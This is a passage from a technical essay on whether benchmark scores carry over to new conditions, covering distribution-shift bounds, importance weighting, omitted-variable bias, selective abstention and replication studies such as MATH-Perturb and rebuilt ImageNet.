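Everything here depends on the 0.2. Test results can support that figure up to 100 lines, but the bound needs it to hold for longer programs too. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to get $L$ from the model's own parameters instead. They assume covariate shift, with a Wasserstein distance between the inputs of at most $\rho$. They also assume that the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of the model's output, and that the output changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of input distance, where $L_f$ comes from the weights. Their theorem is

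$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \rho\,L_\ell L_f$$

In their worked example, the model is a straight line, $f(x)=wx+b$, the answers are +1 or −1, and the loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$. This loss is at least 1 whenever the model's sign is wrong, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. The hinge loss has a slope of at most 1 and the model has a slope of $|w|$, so the loss can rise by at most $|w|$ times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs. When the inputs are one-dimensional, this distance can be computed exactly by sorting two samples of equal size and pairing them in order. If $w=2$ and the distance is 0.05, the loss can rise by at most 0.1.

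The theorem is false as stated, however, because its proof compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same correct answer. A construction in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) breaks it. In whole numbers, suppose the question is whether a number is odd. The benchmark contains only the odd numbers from 1 to 999, users ask only about the even numbers from 2 to 1,000, and the model always answers yes. Its output never changes, so $L_f$ is 0, and the theorem implies that its error on the users' questions is no higher than on the benchmark, where it is 0. In fact the model gets every one of the users' questions wrong, although each number has moved by only one. Covariate shift holds, since each number has the same correct answer for everybody. (Anyone worried that the even numbers lie outside the support of P can give them a tiny probability,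 which hardly changes the result.)

The bound also needs a limit on how quickly the correct answers change. If their distribution changes by at most $L_y$ in total variation per unit of distance, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound becomes $R_P(f)+\rho(L_\ell L_f+L_y)$. For the odd and even numbers, $L_y$ is 1, and the bound correctly allows an error of 100%. But a model's weights contain no information about $L_y$. The straight-line example avoids this problem only because each new input has the same correct answer as the old input paired with it.

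The distance $\rho$ is also unknown. Gokavarapu and colleagues let the user choose it or estimate it from samples. They list better estimates among the open problems because the sampling error depends on the number of dimensions.

### Why L is so large for language models

Finding the exact $L$ of a neural network is computationally hard, so researchers usually bound each component and combine the results. When one component feeds into the next, their constants multiply (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). If each of a hundred successive components could double a difference, the bound would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, even if the network never stretches a real input that much. Standard self-attention, which lets a transformer relate the words of a text to one another, has no finite constant over all inputs.

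In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with $L$ below 10 predicted the next piece of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound on $L$ rise to $10^{264}$. If the loss has a slope of 1, P and Q would have to be less than $10^{-264}$ apart for this guarantee to rule anything out.

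The true sensitivity is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. But the derivation needs a limit that also holds on untested inputs, which results from one batch don't provide. Better training methods may help. Newhouse and colleagues reduced the bound for a small image classifier from 7,618.8 to 15.2 with no loss of accuracy.

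No training method can make the correct answers change gradually between similar questions, though. "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?" differ by one digit, but only 97 is prime. A distance measure that put those two questions far apart would have to rely on already knowing the answers.

Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, do derive a Wasserstein bound for transformers, using a different kind of smoothness. They too assume that the correct answer changes gradually, which is reasonable for their arithmetic task. They trained a small model to average four numbers and square the result, using numbers whose fractional part was below 0.5. They then tested it on numbers with a fractional part of 0.5 or more, from six ranges progressively further from the training range, and the error grew with the distance. Their theoretical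 curve has a similar shape, but they chose its constants to display that shape, and they call the bounds qualitative guides. Even with no shift, the bound is three times the error on the original distribution.

### If the model belongs to a limited family

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, make no assumption about smoothness. Their bound is for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and for a model $f$ from some family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers:

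$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac12 D + \lambda$$

$$D = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P(h\neq h') - Q(h\neq h')\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$$

$R_P(f)$ is the ordinary source error. The discrepancy $D$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Differences between P and Q that don't change any pair's disagreement rate don't count, so $D$ can be small even if the supports don't overlap. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the family achieves.

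To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. On a new input, $f$ can be wrong only if it disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong, so $R_Q(f) \le Q(f\neq h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. Replacing Q with P changes the disagreement rate by at most $\tfrac12 D$. Under P, $f$ and $h^*$ disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P(f\neq h^*) \le R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

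Suppose the family for the odd and even numbers consists of cutoff rules, which answer yes up to some number and no above it. Two such rules disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and any run contains nearly as many even numbers as odd ones. The discrepancy term $\tfrac12 D$ is therefore 0.002, although the total variation distance is 1. But the lowest combined error of any cutoff rule on the odd and even numbers is 0.998. The model that always answers yes belongs to this family, and the bound on its error for the even numbers is 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which equals its actual error.

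Adding the correct rule to the family reduces $\lambda$ to 0, but a larger family has more pairs of rules that can disagree. If the family contains every possible rule, $\tfrac12 D$ equals the total variation distance, and the bound is again 1.

In principle, one can estimate $D$ from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source from target. In practice this is difficult, because the definition requires a search over every pair in the family. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes this search as computationally intractable, and a search that misses the worst pair underestimates $D$. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a family is. At a VC dimension of 1,000, reducing that term below 0.1 takes about 60 million inputs from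 each distribution, and the networks behind language models form a far richer family.

Unlabelled inputs can't reveal $\lambda$, however many there are, because $\lambda$ includes the best joint classifier's error under Q, and measuring that error requires correct labels. For spam, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that users generally agree on what counts as spam, so one filter could plausibly serve everybody. Checking this for a new user would require emails that the user has labelled, and with enough of those, one could measure the error of $f$ directly.

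### Two worlds with the same evidence

Even a more sophisticated method needs $\lambda$. For example, an evaluator might have a benchmark's answers but not its question. The answer is yes for every odd number up to 999, and the users' inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000. The question could be "Is the number odd?" or "Is the number at most 1,000?" Both fit the benchmark's answers, but they have opposite answers for every even number. A model that gets 10% of the users' inputs wrong under one question therefore gets 90% wrong under the other. The evaluator has the same evidence in both cases and has to give the same estimate of the error rate, so the estimate will be at least 40 percentage points off in one of them.

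Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove this kind of result for algorithms that learn a classifier. For any such algorithm, and any number of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, there is a set of correct answers for which the target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. Covariate shift holds and the discrepancy is small throughout, but the two worlds differ in $\lambda$, which is 0.998 for the first question and 0 for the second.

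A companion theorem covers the case where $\lambda$ is small but the discrepancy is large. Suppose the source inputs lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with the answer yes up to 70, no from 70 to 90, and yes above 90, and all the target inputs lie above 90. The best cutoff rule on the source switches from yes to no at 70 and gets 10% of the source inputs wrong. If the target answers are all yes, this rule is wrong on every target input, and if they are all no, it is right on every one. Reweighting the source inputs towards the target moves the cutoff to 100 and reverses both results. Both cases are possible even under covariate shift, because the source and target inputs above 90 can alternate without any input appearing in both sets. The available data therefore can't show whether reweighting will help or hurt.

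If the discrepancy and $\lambda$ are both small, the bound guarantees success, and assuming covariate shift adds nothing to the guarantee. Some methods try to make the discrepancy small by training a model to represent source and target inputs alike. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this doesn't help if no single classifier does well on both source and target.

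These examples are contrived, and anyone who could read the question would know which world they were in. But they would be using knowledge about the new answers that benchmark scores don't provide. Similarly, a claim about untested medical questions needs some reason to think that what works for coding and law also works for medicine.

### Treating the model as a black box

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need neither a slope nor a family of models. Their certificate uses only the average and variance of the loss under P, a maximum possible loss, and the Hellinger distance:

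$$\mathrm{Hel}(P,Q)^2 = 1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the supports don't overlap, so unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when some of the inputs are new.

For error rates, the bound has a geometric form. Represent P as an arrow with a coordinate $\sqrt{p(x)}$ for every input $x$. The arrow has length 1, and the part of its squared length that falls on inputs the model gets wrong is $R_P(f)$. The arrow therefore makes an angle $\alpha$, with $\sin^2\alpha = R_P(f)$, with the space of arrows that put nothing on wrong answers. The arrow for Q is at an angle $\theta$ from the arrow for P, with $\cos\theta = 1-\mathrm{Hel}(P,Q)^2$. Its own angle to that space is at most $\alpha+\theta$, so

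$$R_Q(f) \le \sin^2(\alpha+\theta)$$

as long as $\alpha+\theta$ is no more than 90°. Beyond that, the bound is 100%.

How large a shift it covers depends heavily on the error under P. The last two columns suppose that Q is the old mix with some wholly new inputs added:

| Error under P | Distance at which the bound reaches 50% | Share of new inputs at that distance | Worst possible error with that share |
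|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 20% | 28% |
| 28% (model A) | 0.16 | 5% | 32% |

The bound is higher than the last column because it must also cover reweightings at the same distance that put more weight on the inputs the model gets wrong. It reaches 100% at distances of 0.95, 0.83 and 0.69 respectively, where it no longer rules anything out.

Weber and colleagues obtained informative certificates for an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for the language models BERT and DeBERTa on two text-classification tasks. They also randomly changed the mix of classes 100,000 times for an image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews, sometimes including unseen classes. The measured losses stayed within the certified bounds, usually well within them.

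The bound was closer to the actual error in a test with coloured digits, where a classifier had learned to rely on colour and the researchers swapped the colours in part of the data. This is the most favourable case for the method, because with no errors under P, the bound equals the share of swapped digits, and a classifier that uses only colour gets exactly those digits wrong. On a synthetic problem with small networks, two Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the black-box bound hardly changed.

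Estimating the Hellinger distance from samples remains largely unsolved. For free text, the distance measured over exact strings would be close to 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing. A distance measured over subjects would miss any change within a subject.

Recent certificates for language models have the same problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examined a method that sets a model's threshold for declining to answer so that the risk stays below a chosen level. When the researchers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the risk exceeded that level in 14 of 16 cases. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a total variation term to allow for shift, but the researchers chose the size of the shift rather than measuring it in real use.

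The method in *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift. It can return a refusal instead of a certificate, and did so on a real workload. In simulations, it needed about three to four times as many labelled examples when the remaining margin was halved.

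## What can unlabelled data from the new conditions tell us?

Companies that run chatbots usually have many of their users' questions but know the correct answers to few of them. Even without the answers, an evaluator with a large sample of questions from Q can estimate how the mix of questions has changed, which benchmark items resemble the new questions, and how many new questions resemble nothing in the benchmark. To estimate how well the model answers the new questions, the evaluator needs a further assumption.

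### Reweighting and what it costs

Statisticians call the reweighting of old test items importance weighting. Each item's weight is again the ratio $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Shimodaira introduced the method in 2000 as a correction for covariate shift.

Suppose the logs show that coding now makes up 20% of the questions and law 80%, instead of 60% and 40%. Coding items get a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and law items 0.8/0.4 = 2. A's score becomes 64% and B's 66%.

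This correction costs precision. Each law item now counts six times as much as each coding item, so the result depends mainly on the 400 law items. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\nu^2}, \qquad \nu^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[r(x)^2]$$

Here $\nu^2$ is 0.6 × (1/3)² + 0.4 × 2² = 1.67, so the 1,000 items are about as informative as 600 items drawn directly from Q. The standard error of A's score rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points, and the 95% interval for B's 2-point lead runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points. If law had made up 1% of the benchmark but half of Q, the 1,000 items would be only about as informative as 40 from Q.

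For free text, nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell benchmark items from new questions. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an item an 80% chance of being a new question, that item's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, instead fitted a separate probability model to each set of prompts and used the ratio of the two as weights. With these they predicted how four CodeLlama models would score on coding benchmarks, without running any code on the new tasks. Across nine benchmarks, the average error was 1.1% for code correctness and 2.15% for the rate at which a model's first attempt passes the tests. They capped the largest weights so that a few items couldn't dominate the estimate. This reduces noise but adds bias, because the kinds of prompt that have become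 much more common get too little weight.

### Predicting the loss and correcting the prediction

Weights are one way to use the new questions. Another is to train a second model, $\hat g$, to predict from a question how likely A is to get it wrong, and then average its predictions over the new questions. A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\hat g(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[r(x)\,(\ell(f(x),y)-\hat g(x))\big]$$

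The first term is the average predicted loss on the new questions. The second takes the prediction errors on the old questions, which have answers, and weights those errors to match the new mix. If $\hat g$ is right, the errors average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the two terms containing $\hat g$ cancel, leaving the importance-weighted loss.

Say $\hat g$ predicts error rates for A of 25% on coding and 35% on law, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. On the new mix it predicts 33%. With the right weights, the correction adds 3 points and gives the true rate, 36%. With weights for a mix of 40% coding and 60% law, it adds only 1 point and gives 34%. When both $\hat g$ and the weights are wrong, the estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the product of their errors.

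*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes a related correction that adjusts the score using signals such as a judge model's grades. A fitted coefficient sets the size of the adjustment. When the mix of items in use differs from the mix in the test, the coefficient has to be fitted with each item's weight squared, because an item with twice the weight contributes four times as much to the variance.

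### What the representation leaves out

Shi and colleagues argue that once the model and the grading are fixed, the distribution of prompts determines the expected score. This is true of complete prompts, but they calculate their weights from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), and two prompts with similar embeddings can differ greatly in difficulty.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish information that is missing from the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from information that a human reader could see in the text but that gets lost in the representation. Missing information is also a problem in experiments on people. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' recorded traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between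 sites.

Suppose the law items in the made-up benchmark are split evenly between contract law, where A gets 30% wrong, and tax law, where it gets 50% wrong. Among the new users, three-quarters of the law questions are about tax. An evaluator whose representation only distinguishes coding from law will still estimate an error of 36%, but the true figure is 0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%.

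Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived an exact formula for this kind of bias in causal inference, which Lin and colleagues adapted to language models. Let $g$ and $r$ be the expected loss and the weight given all the relevant information, and $g_h$ and $r_h$ the best versions based on the representation alone. Then

$$\text{true loss} - \text{estimate} = \mathbb{E}_P[(g-g_h)(r-r_h)]$$

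For tax items, the loss estimate is 10 points too low and the weight is 2 instead of 3. For contract items, the loss estimate is 10 points too high and the weight is 2 instead of 1. The loss error and the weight error have the same sign on every law item, so their products add up instead of cancelling. Law items are 40% of the benchmark, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 4 points. There would be no bias if A were equally good at both kinds of law, or if the share of tax questions among the law questions hadn't changed.

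An evaluator who doesn't know what is missing can't calculate this product, but can bound it:

$$\text{bias}^2 \le \rho^2\, C_Y^2\, C_D^2\, \sigma^2\, \nu^2$$

| Term | Meaning | Source | Value in the tax example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the representation | Old items with answers | 0.44 |
| $\nu$ | Root mean square of the weights, as in the effective sample size | Old and new inputs | 1.29 |
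| $C_Y$ | $C_Y^2$ is the share of $\sigma^2$ that the missing information would explain | Assumption | 0.14 |
| $C_D$ | $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which the missing information would increase $\nu^2$ | Assumption | 0.49 |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the errors in the loss and in the weights | Assumption, at most 1 | 1 |

With the true values, the two sides are equal, and the product is again 4 points. (Lin and colleagues define $\rho$ as the square of the correlation. This appears to be a slip, since the original formula uses the correlation itself.)

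The evaluator has to choose upper limits for the last three terms. With $\sigma=0.4$, $\nu=1.29$, $C_Y=C_D=0.3$ and the worst case $\rho=1$, the bias is at most 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 1.29, or about 4.6 percentage points. If the estimated error is 36%, the true error could then be anywhere from 31.4% to 40.6%. Raising both $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to 0.5 increases the bound to 12.9 points. An evaluator unwilling to assume anything about the loss can set both $C_Y$ and $\rho$ to 1, which gives a bound of 15.5 points if $C_D$ is 0.3.

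The same formula applies to the difference between two models. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, missing information could cancel B's 2-point lead by explaining only 3.5% of the remaining variance in the item-by-item differences and increasing $\nu^2$ by 3.5%.

Lin and colleagues suggest two ways to choose plausible limits. The evaluator can build a richer representation and measure how much it improves on the current one. If no richer representation is available, the evaluator can remove some features and measure how much the smaller set misses. Both methods set the limits by comparing representations, so the limits could be far off if none of those representations includes the important variable.

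The right limits also seem to vary widely between tasks. In two experiments, Lin and colleagues trained small models to do well under the worst case that the bound allows. For detecting hate speech on a different website, accuracy improved most when $\rho\, C_Y C_D$ was around 0.06. For judging the emotional tone of sentences after a shift in the writers' intent, which the text doesn't fully reveal, the best value was around 0.8.

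### Small edits to competition problems

MATH is a benchmark of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 PhD students edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one, which makes the problem require more difficult mathematics. Both kinds of edit change the answer.

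One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order and the second must sit directly between the first and the third, which lowers the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of its failures it treated the new condition as the old one.

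All 18 models they tested did much worse on the hard versions. These are four of them, all older models:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The changes hardly showed in the embeddings. For each edited problem, Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 originals by how similar their embeddings were to its own. On a scale where 1 means the right original always came first, the simple versions scored 0.995 and the hard versions 0.986. An embedding like this can reflect a problem's topic without reflecting whether the usual solution still works.

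Lin and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the edited problems, treating MATH as P and each edited set as Q. To fit the weights and the loss predictor, they tried representations ranging from word-category counts to older language models and GPT-4.1 itself. The standard doubly robust estimate overstated performance on both edited sets, and by more on the hard one.

Most of the representations gave a $\nu^2$ of about 1.2 for the hard set. In the made-up benchmark, a fall in coding's share from 60% to 38% would produce the same value. The value is low because the representations missed most of the difference, but an evaluator could find it reassuring, since the effective sample size is still 83% of the original. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger $\nu^2$. One set of word categories gave a large negative value, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues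 take it as a sign that P and Q may barely overlap.

They then increased the assumed strength of the missing information until the bound reached GPT-4.1's true performance. The hard set required a much greater strength than the simple one. This procedure used the correct answers to the edited problems, so it measures how much the estimate had missed. It doesn't show that an evaluator without those answers would have chosen wide enough limits.

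### Accepting or rejecting a whole set of inputs

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether a classifier is safe to use on the new inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a procedure for this. A learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the new inputs or accepts them and supplies a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

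- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs in Q have the same distribution as those in P, the learner accepts.

The definition needs both soundness and completeness, because a learner could be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting. It assumes that one rule from a known family gives the correct answers under both P and Q, but it assumes nothing about the inputs in Q. If no rule in the family fits perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of $\lambda$ plus $\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is again the lowest combined error of any single rule on source and target. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on $\lambda$.

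For example, suppose the correct answer is yes below some cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 and no above it. If the highest training example labelled yes is at 69.9 and the lowest labelled no is at 70.1, the cutoff must lie between them, and the training data determine the answer for every input outside that gap. If 1% of the new inputs fall inside the gap, the learner's error on them all is at most 1%, however much the new inputs differ from the training data in other ways.

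In many dimensions the gap is harder to find, and the more general method is moment matching. The learner compares averages under P and Q, such as the averages of each coordinate, its square, and products of several coordinates. If they all match closely, the learner fits a polynomial to the labelled examples and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works if the true rule lies everywhere between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared difference is small under P. The squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average under Q must also be small if the moments match.

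How long this takes depends on the family of rules and on the number of dimensions, $d$:

| Family of rules | Distribution of source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One flat boundary through the origin | Log-concave, such as a bell curve | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Any one flat boundary, no noise | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| The region inside $k$ flat boundaries | Gaussian or random bits | $d^{\tilde O(k^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
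| Decision trees of size $s$ | Random bits | $d^{O(\log (s/\epsilon))}$ |
| Convex regions | Gaussian | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |

Convex regions are much harder to test than to learn, since learning them without shift takes only about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps. The same holds for monotone rules, whose answer can only switch from no to yes as the inputs increase.

In their paper on intersections of halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues found a faster method for several flat boundaries through the origin, if each answer makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples. They also proved that, without this condition, a broad class of algorithms cannot run in polynomial time even for a single flat boundary. When nearly all the training answers are the same, the examples contain little information about where the boundary lies, and Q may put many inputs near it. *Learning Neural Networks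 with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient testing to regression, including with some neural networks. None of these results covers a language model that answers in free text.

### Why a test may reject harmless shifts

Completeness requires acceptance only when the inputs haven't changed at all. If every new input in the cutoff example were below 50, the classifier would make no mistakes, but moment matching would still reject the set because their average had changed.

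Tiny shifts can also cause a rejection. If inputs have an average square of 1 and one in 10,000 moves to the value 1,000, the average square jumps to about 101. Yet the total variation distance is at most 0.0001, so the error can rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) replaced the matching requirement with an upper limit on such averages, and removed outliers that pushed them above it. Their learners accept any shift whose total variation distance is below a constant multiple of $\epsilon$.

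*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) presents learners that must accept a wider set of harmless shifts. These learners also separate testing from training, which would matter to anyone who wants to check an existing large model.

### Abstaining on single inputs

If a fifth of the new questions are about medicine and the rest are familiar, rejecting all of them discards the model's good answers. A PQ learner (named after the distributions P and Q) instead produces a classifier and a selector, which determines for each input whether the classifier will answer. The selector may reject at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs from P. For an input from Q, the probability that the selector accepts it and the classifier gets it wrong must also be at most $\epsilon$.

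Goel and colleagues note that such a learner abstains on at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\epsilon$ of the inputs from Q. If 20% of the new questions were medical and the mix were otherwise unchanged, it would answer at least $80\% - \epsilon$ of all the questions. However, the limit on errors is a share of all inputs, including those it abstains on. If it answered only 5% of the new inputs and $\epsilon$ were 2%, up to 40% of its answers could be wrong.

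Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, study learners that guarantee individual predictions. The basic learner answers only when all the rules in the family that fit the training data give the same answer. In the cutoff example, it would abstain between 69.9 and 70.1 and answer everywhere else. If the true rule belongs to the family, every guaranteed answer is correct under any Q, but the learner may abstain on most inputs if Q concentrates where these rules give different answers.

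*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the source distribution can be anything, an efficient method for judging a whole set of inputs can be converted into one for judging single inputs, although judging single inputs seems much harder. When the method rejects a set, it has in effect distinguished the source distribution from the new one, and repeated rejections can locate the regions where the two differ. Earlier work had shown that the single-input problem is hard, so the whole-set problem is hard too, even for one flat boundary. A learner can avoid this difficulty for flat boundaries if, before seeing the new inputs, it can request the answers to inputs of its own choice.

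Efficient single-input learners exist for particular source distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended them to several new families by repeatedly removing regions that hold far more new inputs than old ones. The guarantee weakens quickly when no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best joint rule has a 1% error on the source, no other rule does better there, and the learner may abstain on 10% of source inputs. The bound on wrong answers is then already above 20%. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

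### What no unlabelled sample can reveal

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate a model's error rate on new data from its confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The share of new inputs below that threshold is the predicted error rate. Across a range of image and language datasets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

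They also prove that every method, including this one, must fail on some shifts. Without restrictions on the classifier, we can determine its accuracy from unlabelled inputs only if our assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and answers.

In the flu example, 10.8% of patients cough when 1% have flu. Suppose the share who cough rises to 26%, and a classifier predicts "no flu" for everyone. If this is covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, and the classifier's error is about 2%. If it is label shift, flu patients cough as often as before, so 20% of patients must now have flu and the error is 20%. Further records of who coughs would fit both explanations equally well, however many we collected.

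*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers. With no restriction on the shift, a method without labels from the new conditions can guarantee that the set contains the right answer often enough for every class only by making some sets needlessly large. Han, Qu and colleagues therefore label a sample of the new inputs. With ten classes, a 90% target for each class and 95% confidence overall, their method needs at least 57 labelled examples per class before it can exclude any class from a set.

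Labels also let us estimate a model's error directly. If A gets 36% of the new questions wrong, labelling about 420 of them chosen at random would give a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.6 points. This interval is as narrow as the earlier bound on the bias, and it requires no assumption about $C_Y$, $C_D$ or $\rho$.

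## Do scores and rankings carry over to new test sets?

Evaluators can test many models on both the old test set and labelled examples from new conditions. If the scores change in a regular way, evaluators can use the pattern to predict how other models will do on the new examples. The best-known experiment of this kind was on ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had used to compare competing image classifiers for almost a decade.

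### Rebuilding ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid crowd workers to select the images in grids of 48 that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained images from the original test set, so the researchers could choose new images with similar selection frequencies. The new set had 10,000 images, ten for each class.

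Every model did worse on the new test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error was only about one point. But the order of the models hardly changed, with the original leader coming third and the model originally in fourth place coming first.

The newest models' advantage grew slightly on the new images. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and to 1.7 points on a similarly rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. If scores had dropped because researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same test images, that advantage should have shrunk, since the newest models would have benefited most from the tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, although they couldn't rule out that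 tuning had raised every model's old score by the same amount.

They also made two easier versions of the test from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

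The 14-point range is about as large as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few others with similar accuracy. All the images were correctly labelled, so a detail of how they were selected affected accuracy about as much as years of progress did.

The drop in the first row is puzzling because the original test had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than the new one. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias to noise in these frequencies. An image that 60% of all workers would select has about a 17% chance of getting eight or more votes out of ten. Raw search results contain many such images, so some of those chosen to match an original image at 80% had reached that figure by chance. The new set was therefore harder than its measured frequencies suggested, which accounts for part of the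 drop.

### A line on the probit scale

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P and fitted a straight line. The quality of the fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the results on Q that the line accounts for:

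| Shift from P to Q | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt version | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects to new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

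Neural networks often fell on the same line as much older methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Training a model for longer, or on more data from P, only moved it along that line.

Miller (2022), the study's first author, found a similar pattern in text. For *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller wrote new test sets for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia. When the passages came from other kinds of text, all models scored sharply lower, but their ranking often stayed the same.

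The lines are straightest on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on a bell curve. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The relation is

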